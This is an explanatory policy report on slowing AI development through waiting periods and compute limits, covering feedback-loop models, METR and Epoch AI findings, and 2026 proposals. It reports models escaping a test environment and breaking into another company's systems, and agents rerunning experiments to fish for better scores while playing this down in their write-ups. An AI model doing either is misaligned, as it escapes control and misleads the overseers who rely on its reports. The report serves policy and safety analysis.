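# Deployment speed limits and compute governance as ways to slow feedback loops in AI development

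## What are the feedback loops, and where could they be slowed?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI models by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips. They sell access to each model, and their own staff use it, partly to help build the next one. Sales pay for more chips and AI help speeds up research, so each model brings the next one closer. Engineers call this a positive feedback loop, where "positive" means that the output of a process increases its own input, not that the result is good.

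In 2026, researchers and some heads of AI companies began to propose rules that would weaken these loops. A deployment speed limit would restrict how soon a developer may put a new model to use, or how capable that model may be. Compute governance would restrict computing power ("compute"), meaning the chips and the operations they perform. Most of the concrete proposals date from the second half of 2026, so nearly all the evidence about their effects comes from mathematical models rather than experience.

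### Strength and delay

If each new model takes a year to build and makes a developer's research 50% faster, then after three years research runs 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, times as fast as at the start. A rule could reduce the loop's strength, which is how much each round adds, or lengthen its delay, which is how long each round takes. Halving the strength to 25% would lower the three-year factor to just under 2. If the delay instead grew from 12 months to 18, only two rounds would fit in three years, and the factor would be 2.25. In general, a loop with strength *s* and delay *d* multiplies its starting level by (1 + *s*)^(*t*/*d*) after a time *t*.

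With a longer delay, the developer still reaches a given level, but later. The factor of 3.4 takes four and a half years instead of three. The loop's strength, meaning the percentage each round adds, also matters because it is unlikely to stay constant in AI development. Growth keeps accelerating if each round adds a larger percentage than the last, and tapers off if each round adds a smaller one, even though the loop continues.

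### Four loops

In the research loop, also known as recursive self-improvement, a developer gives its newest model to its own researchers. The model writes code, runs experiments and produces training data. The researchers find better methods sooner, use them to train a better model, and give that model more of the work in the next round. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code by June 2026. Research does not speed up in proportion, since researchers who get their code at once may still wait weeks for an experiment to finish. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and gave this loop as the main cause. The strength of the loop is still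 being measured and disputed.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), described the revenue loop, in which compute yields stronger models, stronger models yield better products, more people pay for them, and the revenue buys the next round of compute. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's compute and annual recurring revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Compute, measured by the electric power it draws, rose from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then about 1.9, while revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then more than $20 billion.

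The two series fit the loop, but they would look much the same if investors had paid for the chips and the chips had then made more sales possible. In that case, the return path from revenue to compute would explain little of the growth. Anthropic's finances suggest that investors' money is at least part of the explanation. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took that figure from the company's stock market prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion in commitments and put revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Even $567 billion is more than eight years of revenue at that rate. So the loop depends on the revenue that investors expect as well as on the revenue already earned.

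The data loop also starts with use. Customers' requests, complaints and corrections show what people want and where a model fails. The developer trains on these records, the model improves, and more people use it. There is less evidence for this loop than for the others. Much depends on how well training on easily collected data, such as data from games, simulated environments and internal use, carries over to messy tasks like booking flights, a question that came up in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* If it carries over well, a developer can produce most of its data internally. Otherwise it needs customers, and a rule that delays public release would slow learning as well as sales.

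Competition links the developers' feedback loops. When one developer releases a stronger model, its rivals risk losing customers and investors, so they have more to lose by spending an extra month on safety testing. If they hurry, the first developer also has more to lose by being cautious. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus shows the company making "closing the loop" of AI research the core of its business plan, arguing that it will otherwise lose to its rivals, and ruling out slowing down alone.

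The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma may be a little too pessimistic. A developer might gladly slow down if its rivals did too. In that case the obstacle is trust, and reliable checks on everyone might be enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each developer would still want to cheat, so a rule would also need penalties.

### What already slows them

All of these loops face constraints. Research problems tend to get harder as people solve the easy ones, and extra workers help only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats useful research effort as the smaller of the raw supply of effort and the capacity to divide, coordinate and recombine the work. If only a thousand researchers can share a project, assigning a million AI researchers to it adds little. But better software for coordinating teams of AI agents raises this limit, and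 AI systems can help write that software.

Chips and power take time to supply. Using figures from mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a developer could rent a modest number of chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre would take one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute would add about a year between planning a model and deploying it. If the trend at the time continued, a developer would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but with the longer waits, that would happen around 2035. Epoch AI also expected investors to commit money in steps, checking returns before each one. Friar describes OpenAI's practice similarly, but Anthropic's plans suggest that the steps have become very large.

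If chips do arrive more slowly, AI capabilities should also grow more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, it estimates that agents will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the past trend suggests. The estimate assumes that growth in compute drove that trend.

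The revenue loop can also run in reverse. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic owes its cloud providers fixed sums while its customers can leave at any time. If sales fell, Anthropic would have less to spend on its next model, which would make that model harder to sell.

Politics can also slow these feedback loops. Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress* argued that very fast progress provokes resistance through strain inside the companies, disputes over compute and public backlash. Some of this has happened. In July 2026, *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported that the push for a moratorium on data centres was going mainstream among Democrats in the US House of Representatives. The same month, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the US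 government had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

### Where the compute goes

A company can use a chip to train a new model, test a research idea, run an existing model for its staff or serve a paying customer, but only one at a time. When it divides up its compute, it is therefore deciding which feedback loops get more. Differences in hardware limit this choice somewhat. According to Friar, OpenAI trains its best models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines.

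Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative breakdown of a developer's compute. Capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable, uses 64%. This includes experiments, data generation, training new models and running existing models to support any of these. Serving customers uses 19%, safeguards against misuse 4%, and other research, such as safety work, another 4%, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but Dean and Larsen count it towards capabilities because the developer then trains on the results. Developers do not publish audited figures that would confirm this breakdown.

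A developer can deploy the same model internally and externally. Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model for its own work, including AI research, and it drives the research loop. External deployment, which makes the model available to customers or the public, drives the revenue and data loops. Because a developer can use a model internally for months without releasing it, a government that regulates only releases would leave the research loop unregulated.

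Some risks arise before a model is released to the public or used for research. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was a research prototype that, as Nolan reported, OpenAI never meant to release. A limit on public release would not have applied to the prototype, and a limit on using models for research probably wouldn't have either, since it was still being tested.

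### Where the two tools act

The main form of deployment speed limit is a waiting period. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that developers use only models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine, for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish waits that apply only to internal use from "uniform" waits that also delay access for customers. They also describe a freeze, which bars models above a chosen level of capability from AI research altogether.

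A government could limit compute in two broad ways. It could limit the total number of chips a developer has, or it could set a research compute cap, which limits only the compute used for capabilities research.

| Loop | Waiting period | Limit on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Lengthens the delay: the newest model cannot yet help to build its successor | Lowers the strength: each round has fewer experiments and less training |
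| Revenue | Delays sales only if the wait covers customers | A limit on total chips leaves less to sell; a research cap frees chips for customers and may raise revenue |
| Data | Delays customer data only if the wait covers customers | Leaves less compute for training on the data |
| Competition | Eases the pressure if rivals must wait too | Eases the pressure if rivals face the same limit |

The division is imperfect, because a developer with fewer chips may also need longer to finish each training run. The entry for revenue also involves a tradeoff. In Dean and Larsen's example, shifting compute away from capabilities research raises the customers' share from 19% to 51%. This weakens the research loop immediately, but it also earns the developer money that could later buy more chips. If research kept a fixed percentage of the developer's compute, the amount it used would still grow as the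 total grew.

### From a pause to pacing

The idea of deliberately slowing AI reached a wide public in March 2023, when Elon Musk and a group of AI experts signed an open letter. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) records that they asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to what developers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive people, so there was little misbehaviour to study. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

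Compute governance began separately and with narrower aims. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 placed duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These measures governed who could buy chips and which models received scrutiny, but did not set a pace for AI development.

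Calls for a stop continued, and in late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a letter against the development of superintelligence. AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatures. In 2026 the developers joined in. That June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would make a coordinated pause possible. DigiconAsia reported that the company's representatives compared the problem to arms control and said that several major laboratories in different countries would have to act together.

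On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counted 1,224 signatures; Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Who signed matters more than how many, since an early tally that Mowshowitz quotes put the signatories at about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI workforce. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the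 wording far too mild.

Proposals followed quickly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) added that Pachocki favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules. That month Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and then a global agreement. Anthropic would commit on its own only to the evaluators.

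By November most of these writers were using the word "pacing", but with different meanings. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses it to mean delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability, and argues that companies should start as soon as possible. IFP, a think tank, would wait until automated research crosses a defined threshold of risk, and then give companies reasons to move compute and staff towards serving customers or safety work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, uses it to mean choosing a speed, which allows for going faster when institutions can cope.

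## How strong is the loop in which AI speeds up AI research?

A rule that slows the research loop will change little if AI adds little to the speed of AI research. But if AI has already doubled that speed and each better model adds more, the rule could determine whether several years of progress take several years or a few months. Few people have measured the speedup, and the best measurement comes from inside a company that controlled what outside researchers could publish.

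### Progress at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had invited it to do so, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it free use of their models. According to METR's account, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its staff saw figures on each stage of training and the compute each used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

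The main public measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about twice as fast after October 2025 as before. This estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

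METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than at twice that pace. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

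Readers cannot check most of this, because the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and said the redactions protect information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose which findings depend on redacted material, and added that much of this material has more than one plausible interpretation. The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Outsiders can therefore examine the doubling itself but have to rely on METR's judgment about its cause.

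The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment or see the redacted evidence.

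### Other explanations for the doubling

Something other than AI assistance could have made Anthropic faster. After METR published, nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun two years earlier, pointed out that OpenAI's scores had changed in a very similar way in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic didn't speed up until late 2025, by about the same factor, perhaps because it adopted the same kind of training later.

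This is a good objection because it would explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies, some of which had sped up earlier. It is also consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. The disagreement is about 2026. A new way of training should raise the rate of progress once, while a strengthening research loop should keep raising it. The public data cover about a year since the change, which is too short to tell these apart, and METR's reasons for favouring AI assistance as the explanation are redacted.

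A second possibility is that one unusually large model accounts for much of the change. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with more compute than the trend predicts, in which case progress could slow again once compute returns to the trend. The estimated speedup also depends heavily on where the new trend line starts. In Anthropic's estimates from that spring, progress sped up 1.86 times if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it came at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series.

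In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways to see how much depends on Mythos. A jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the line after it is also 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone does not fit, because the later unreleased models rise further and further above the old trend. So even on this more sceptical reading, Anthropic's progress is more than 60% faster than before, though the reason remains unsettled.

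The technology writer Ramez Naam doubted the scores. Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate their scores compared with Epoch AI's independent evaluations. Naam tried to correct for this by converting Mythos Preview's score to a public scale. The correction could shrink the jump at Mythos, but it does less to undermine the evidence for a change in trend because, as nostalgebraist noted, Anthropic's acceleration also appears in the public index, without internal scores or unreleased models.

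There is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on well-specified tasks. The evidence that AI is the main reason is weaker, especially for the industry as a whole.

### Can a model do the research by itself?

While METR studied people working with AI, Epoch AI tested what models can do alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes the experiment. The models had to come up with a new training method, write the code for it, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on that method. Each received 3,000 hours of AI chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

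Neither came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it. But Sol's method also made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models claimed more than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote during its work that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A developer that used such agents would need people to check their results, which would use up part of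 the time saved.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper. Astra did best, by partly reproducing the published method. Fable 5.1 tried the same but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea once it is known.

These results are compatible with METR's. A model can make a research team much faster without being able to replace it, as long as people choose the questions and throw out the bad answers. In April 2026 Anthropic said that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". The Epoch AI experiment is also demanding, since its standard is a single published method, and it would miss many small improvements.

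According to Anthropic's figures, the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cites these figures and a case in which AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research.

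### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better?

Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It compounds only if better AI adds to the research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Economists have a simple equation for this. Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a developer gets out of a given amount of compute, and let *R* be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

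growth rate of *S* = *R* / *S*^*b*

The exponent *b* describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, then once software is twice as efficient, the next 1% improvement takes twice as much effort. If *b* is 0.5, it takes about 1.4 times as much. The equation simplifies one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which also allowed for researchers getting in one another's way.

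With human researchers, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. If hiring stopped, progress would slow, because *S*^*b* would keep rising. If research were fully automated, doubling software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* would grow in proportion to *S*. The growth rate would then be proportional to *S* / *S*^*b*, or *S*^(1 − *b*).

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If *b* is 0.5, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six, so progress speeds up. If *b* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *b* is 1.5, the second takes 17 months and the third takes 24, so progress slows even though AI does all the work and keeps improving.

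Researchers often state the same condition in terms of the "returns to research effort", *r*, which in this simple version equals 1/*b*. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate *r* for three fields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

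That is a strong conclusion to draw from limited data. The estimates come from a period when people did the research, and the easy ideas may run out faster later. The condition also assumes full automation. As long as people do an essential part of the work, doubling the number of AI researchers does not double *R*. Chan and colleagues think that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level at which the loop would run away, but that the newest systems are probably approaching it.

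### Why more AI researchers may not be enough

AI researchers would have to wait for experiments just as people do. The simplest way to include this is to make research effort a product of labour *L* and experimental compute *C*, each raised to a power. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used a version that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had proposed:

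*R* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

With these exponents, ten times as much labour and the same compute produce about 3.5 times as much research. If compute stays fixed, *R* grows only as *S*^0.55, so progress speeds up only if *b* is below 0.55 rather than below 1. If Ho and Whitfill's estimates describe the returns to labour and compute together, holding compute fixed would lower them from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.7–1.05, and only the highest would still be above 1.

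Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which alone would raise research effort by a factor of 1.6 each year under the same formula. Cutting compute could therefore slow the loop even if AI supplied all the labour.

A Cobb-Douglas function may also overstate the effect of extra labour, because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing compute. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how far research effort can rise. The table shows how much research effort rises if compute stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

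| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In the first column, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the research effort. σ may therefore matter more for a rule on AI development than the next model's capabilities.

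Nobody knows the value of σ. Greenblatt's exponents do not help to estimate it, because the formula assumes σ is 1. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. On the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must. Researchers may learn little from a small experiment about what works in a very large model, but they already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI could help them get better at it.

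We have a firmer estimate of how well coding can replace the other parts of a researcher's job, such as thinking and planning experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, though it warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa pointed out that if the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, and coding had taken up half of people's time, the amount of code could at most have doubled. Kwa concluded from the eightfold increase that σ between coding and other research work is probably at least 0.5, though this is not direct evidence about compute.

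#### How much faster are the researchers?

One can also use these formulas in reverse to estimate how much AI must be helping people if it has doubled the pace of research. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the pace on the same compute requires researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is higher, at about ten times. Part of the progress in capabilities comes from bigger training runs, so software progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then raised the estimate because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

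Direct estimates tend to be lower. Assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding, Kwa took the square root of the eightfold increase in code and got 2.8. AI may write longer code for the same job, and some of it is barely useful, so Kwa settled on about 2.5. This estimate is from July 2026 and covers only help with coding. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast.

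Anthropic's staff now informally report a higher figure, a speedup of about 12 times from the company's internal models, according to Cotra. Such reports deserve some suspicion. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In April, when Anthropic's employees were reporting a fourfold productivity gain, Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold gain was very unlikely. It would be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking.

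The answer depends heavily on the starting measurement. If research has sped up 1.4 times, which is METR's figure when it includes other companies, researchers would have to be 1.8 times as fast under Greenblatt's exponents. For a speedup of 2.9 times, the top of METR's range, they would have to be almost seven times as fast. The lower figure fits the survey, and the higher one is closer to what Anthropic's staff report.

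### The time each round takes

If *b* is below 1 and AI does all the research, the growth equation implies that each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and that efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date. Nobody in the field seems to think this would happen, but people use such models to judge how explosive the research loop could become. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) showed that the infinity depends on an unrealistic assumption.

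The equation models improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In reality, each round of the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The gains must add up without limit, and the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, however large the gains per round.

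Ord's illustration comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does the work of making computers faster, and each round of work doubles their speed. Each doubling then halves the time the next round takes. If the first round takes two years, the second takes one, the third six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds are the same as before and end after three years and nine months. Every later round takes three months, so after five years the computers have doubled in speed nine times and are 512 times as fast as at the start. That is still extremely fast, but the growth has become exponential and will never reach infinity.

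If the percentage gain rose with each round, growth would keep accelerating even at a fixed generation time. Ord considers such growth, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, the normal case for the research loop. The result therefore does not rule out an explosion in the everyday sense, since a 512-fold increase could overwhelm a government as easily as an infinite increase could. It does establish that the minimum generation time strongly affects how the fastest scenarios unfold. A legally required waiting period would raise that minimum.

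Without such a rule, the minimum generation time depends on the slowest step that developers cannot avoid. At present this is probably the training run, which can take three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. But developers can also improve an existing model through further training, and more efficient methods can shorten the run itself. Ord adds that an AI system could rewrite the software it works through without changing the underlying model. No one yet knows how much these shortcuts could reduce the generation time.

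## What would a waiting period for new models do?

A waiting period would set a minimum generation time only if it covered the use that drives the research loop. A rule could keep a new model from the public, from the developer's own researchers, or from both. Governments have mostly acted on public release so far, whereas most proposals from 2026 concern the researchers' access.

### Delaying only the public release

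Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and a rule keeps it off the market until April. For three months the developer earns nothing from the model and learns nothing from its customers. But the developer's researchers can use the model right away, and by April they may have used it to train a better one. They can also use the chips that would have served the model's customers. So the waiting period leaves the research loop as strong as before, or slightly stronger.

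METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that misuse or misbehaviour inside the company could do unacceptable harm even before a model's release. Thieves could also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as soon as they exist.

Claude Mythos is the best-known case of a delayed public release. Anthropic's staff began using its first version on 24 February 2026. Four months later, when *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared, the public still could not use it. The essay tentatively recommended that developers not delay a release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

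Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, used a chart in METR's report on Anthropic to estimate the gap between the company's best internal and public models. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal model scored about 5 points higher, on average, on the company's capabilities index. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the gap would be larger if counted from the day the first employee used it.

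The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and released models to grow. If progress becomes twice as fast, a four-month head start covers twice as much progress. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he also pointed out that releasing a model takes a lot of work that research does not, such as building safeguards against misuse, designing the product, getting legal approval and training the model to make slides. A company that expects superintelligence to earn far more than its current products has less and less reason to do this work.

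Anthropic needs sales to cover its fixed payments to cloud providers, which gives it a reason not to delay releases. Even so, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

Delaying a release can slow rivals' research loops, because rivals can use a public model in their own research or train on its outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this as perhaps the biggest drawback of releasing a model. A delay probably also lowers, at least for a while, the risk that someone uses a dangerous new model for a biological or cyber attack. But neither effect limits how fast the leading developer improves its own models.

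### Keeping new models out of research

The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag is the longest of the current proposals. The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

Customers would not have to wait, so the public would probably get each model before the developer's researchers could use it, whereas researchers now get models first. The waiting period would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to match its own.

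The lag could depend on a model's capability instead of its age. Under this version, which elifland and romeo also describe, researchers could use a brand-new model as long as it was no more capable than one the developer had trained nine months earlier. This would let them switch to a cheaper or safer model at once.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a shorter wait. One of its five principles for legislation is a speed limit on self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

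Amodei wanted to draw a line between routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and models building their successors without human intervention or understanding. He compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

In the same essay, he committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. It rules out only research aimed at making future models more capable, so Anthropic can still use the model for safety research.

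It can be unclear when a model has finished training, because developers may save many versions along the way and keep adjusting the last one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (annawang, 2026) proposed starting the waiting period at a more precise point, when the developer files a hash (a short fingerprint of a saved version's exact weights) with an auditor. For a fixed number of calendar days after that, the developer could use that version internally only for safety testing.

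Any change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint, so the developer could not file one version, keep improving it and then start using the improved version without a new wait. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, addresses the same problem by counting the wait from the last change to the weights, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

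Wang proposes that a legislature start with a 10-day waiting period and perhaps raise it to 90 days. The main purpose is to guarantee time for testing, and more capable models may need more time. Some problems appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when a model works on a long task or builds up a memory.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum level of capability would keep harmless models out of the scheme. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. The body that sets the standards would then have to confirm or revoke the decision.

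Developers could keep training during the wait. Wang considered blocking the next round of training too, but rejected this because developers would submit fewer versions for testing if each submission stopped their work, and because better methods would pile up unused, creating an overhang.

### Releasing a model before research can use it

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. Under his amendment, a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Brinton suggested a simpler rule that would allow only publicly released models in internal research, with no fixed waiting period.

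Patel's waiting period starts when a model is released, which is later than Amodei's starts. If a developer needs two months after training to prepare a release, its researchers have to wait about five months in all before they can use the model. A developer that never releases a model could never use it to build a successor. The amendment therefore gives companies a reason to do the work of releasing their models, which Patel thinks they will otherwise neglect.

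The public version could still have restrictions. Patel suggests it might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to build their next model while American companies were waiting. Under his rule, Anthropic could use Mythos in its research only if Fable, its general-use counterpart, had also been available to the public.

He argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public must also be too dangerous to use for building its successor, because every problem a company must solve before release is also one it must solve before handing research over to the model. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they probably cannot catch a group of AI agents tampering with the next model's training data either.

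This argument is persuasive about monitoring, but the word "subset" is too strong. A stranger who spends weeks trying to trick a model into giving dangerous advice is a different problem from a model that pursues its own aims, and a company can screen its employees in a way it can't screen the public. A model could therefore be unsafe to release yet reasonably safe to use internally, at least for a time. Patel's rule would keep that model out of research too, which may be justified if the greater danger comes from the research loop.

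A uniform wait, which covers both researchers and customers, avoids this problem because nobody outside has to receive the model first. But it means going without the revenue, customer data and early warning that a public release provides.

### Long and short development cycles

A fixed waiting period lengthens a short development cycle by a larger proportion than a long one. If a new model takes 270 days to develop, a 90-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If AI has cut development to 20 days, the same wait extends the cycle to 110 days, making it five and a half times as long.

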